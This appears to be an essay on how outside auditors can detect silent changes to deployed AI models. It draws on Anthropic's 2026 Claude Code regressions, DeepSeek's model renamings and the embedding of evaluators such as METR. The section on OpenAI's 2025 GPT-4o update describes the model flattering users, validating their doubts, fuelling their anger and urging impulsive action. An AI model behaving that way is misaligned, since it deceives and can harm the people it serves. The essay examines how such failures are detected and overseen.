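On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the feature clear reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an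 instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply.

The changes overlapped, so the same model name in the same product stood for several configurations within seven weeks. For Claude Opus 4.6 they were:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning history dropped after an idle hour | Length instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
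| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

An auditor who tested the system on 12 April would have done so between two faulty periods, when it was working properly. How an auditor used the system mattered as much as the date. Someone who set the effort level explicitly would have avoided the first change, and someone who ran only short tasks would never have left a session idle for an hour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users' symptoms differed by date and by the features they relied on.

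Each change got past the company's tests for a different reason. The tests found the lower effort setting only slightly less intelligent and much faster, so the company misjudged what users wanted more than it failed to detect a problem. A message in the product explained this change, so it wasn't strictly hidden, though an auditor running Claude Code from a script might not have seen the message. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug in the reasoning history because it occurred only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce.

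The length instruction passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a wider range of tests. On one of these tests, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 3% lower with the instruction in place. If that means 3 percentage points, the drop is about as hard to detect as the fall from 80% to 76.8%. Running the same tasks with and without the instruction makes the drop easier to detect.

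Anthropic's account can also be used to check an outside audit. In early April, before Anthropic had explained anything, Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 actions. *Mystery solved* (2026), a news article, describes it as part of the mounting evidence that the product had got worse. Anthropic's account supports the general finding, since two of the three changes were in force by then. The third, the length instruction, came later and can't have contributed. But logs of ordinary work can't easily separate the effects of the two earlier changes from each other or from those of a change in the work itself. Separating them requires rerunning the same tasks with one setting changed at a time, which only Anthropic could readily do for the reasoning history.

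In 2025, too, users were right that Claude had declined. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation that the company was throttling the model or had quietly replaced it, but Anthropic denied deliberately reducing quality.

### An update that users preferred

OpenAI's best-known case involved a change to the model itself. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that the company began to release on 24 April 2025 and completed the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and on 28 April began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update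 in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy mainly because of what they measured, rather than because of noise. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. A larger test would probably have given the same result with more certainty, because users' approval is a poor measure of a fault that consists of pleasing them. OpenAI suspects that an additional training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped cause the sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company overruled them.

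A provider running an A/B test can also deliberately serve different models under the same name to two auditors with different accounts at the same time. Sending prompts from several accounts would reveal this too, if enough of them were in the test group, but the auditors would still have to ask the provider whether the cause was an experiment or a routing fault.

### A notice that the provider withdrew

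Providers sometimes change their plans after publishing a notice. On 10 September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September it would send every request for its model deepseek-v4-pro to a newer and cheaper model, V4.1 Flash. An auditor who relied on this notice would have treated results from the two halves of September as results from different models. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company later decided to keep V4 Pro in service in response to user demand. This correction appears under the same date as the announcement, so the log doesn't show when DeepSeek reversed its decision. Auditors who depend on such pages should save dated copies.

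DeepSeek did change the models behind other names. The name deepseek-v4-flash pointed to a preview model in April, to a retrained version from 31 July and to V4.1 Flash from 10 September. On 17 October, the company upgraded the model behind deepseek-flash without changing the name, and the model's reported score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, rose from 36.8 to 42.6. DeepSeek disclosed all of these changes.

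### How far to trust a provider's account

Providers decide which incidents to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these reports after many people had noticed something wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how common hidden faults are. The reports probably overrepresent faults that annoy people. If a fault made a chatbot slightly more willing to help with something dangerous, the people who benefited would have no reason to complain.

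First accounts are often incomplete. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of the incident as it unfolded, the entry for 9 September lists two faults, both as resolved. It omits the corrupted tokens, and also Opus 3, which Anthropic added three days later. The entry dates the end of the routing fault to 4 September, but according to the postmortem, Anthropic only began to deploy the repair that day and didn't finish on its own platform until 16 September. An auditor who read the first version and restarted work on 10 September might have collected more faulty outputs. OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophancy update was also brief. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) recalls criticising it as "relatively thin" and welcomes the much fuller second one.

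Even the fuller accounts omit figures an auditor would want. Anthropic's report on the Claude Code problems quantifies only one of the three effects, the 3% drop, and not the lower effort or the lost reasoning, although Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. The general assurances are even harder to assess. Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, but the same report describes choosing a default that it knew to be slightly less intelligent. Both statements can be true if a product's default setting doesn't count as part of the model, but users experience the two together.

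I would not dismiss the reports for these reasons.

 

These reports are still admissions against the company's own interest, so the faults are easy to believe, and they contain details that outsiders can test. An auditor who stored Sonnet 4's answers from late August 2025 can search them for stray Thai characters. An auditor who ran long Claude Code sessions in spring 2026 can check whether the forgetfulness began on 26 March and ended on 10 April. But stored outputs could not confirm a company's denial that it slowed or weakened a model to save money.

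### Auditors inside the company

Some outside evaluators now have access to companies' internal information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could automate research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR marks where its conclusions rely on nonpublic evidence. Readers of the public report would have had little chance of discovering that one person in a staff survey had never directly answered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do a junior colleague's job, and METR expected Anthropic to make this clear.

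The arrangements have since become closer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

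Access to routing records would replace much of the statistical analysis for the two auditors who saw 80% and 60%. Someone inside the company could look up which server handled each request and find within minutes that one account always reached the faulty group. They could also list every change to the serving configuration between two audits, run the old and new configurations on the same prompts, and check whether the company's published dates match its deployment records. Outside auditors can prepare for this by storing the identifier that many providers return with each reply, so that an inside assessor can trace the exact requests that looked wrong.

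Whether an embedded assessor can see those records depends on the agreed scope, and even an assessor with access may not look in the right place. Anthropic's engineers had the routing records in August 2025 and still needed weeks to connect the complaints with the cause. The privacy rules that kept them from reading users' conversations would presumably apply to an assessor too. An assessor who also sends a fixed set of prompts through ordinary customer accounts and compares the results with the internal records might notice a fault before users complain.
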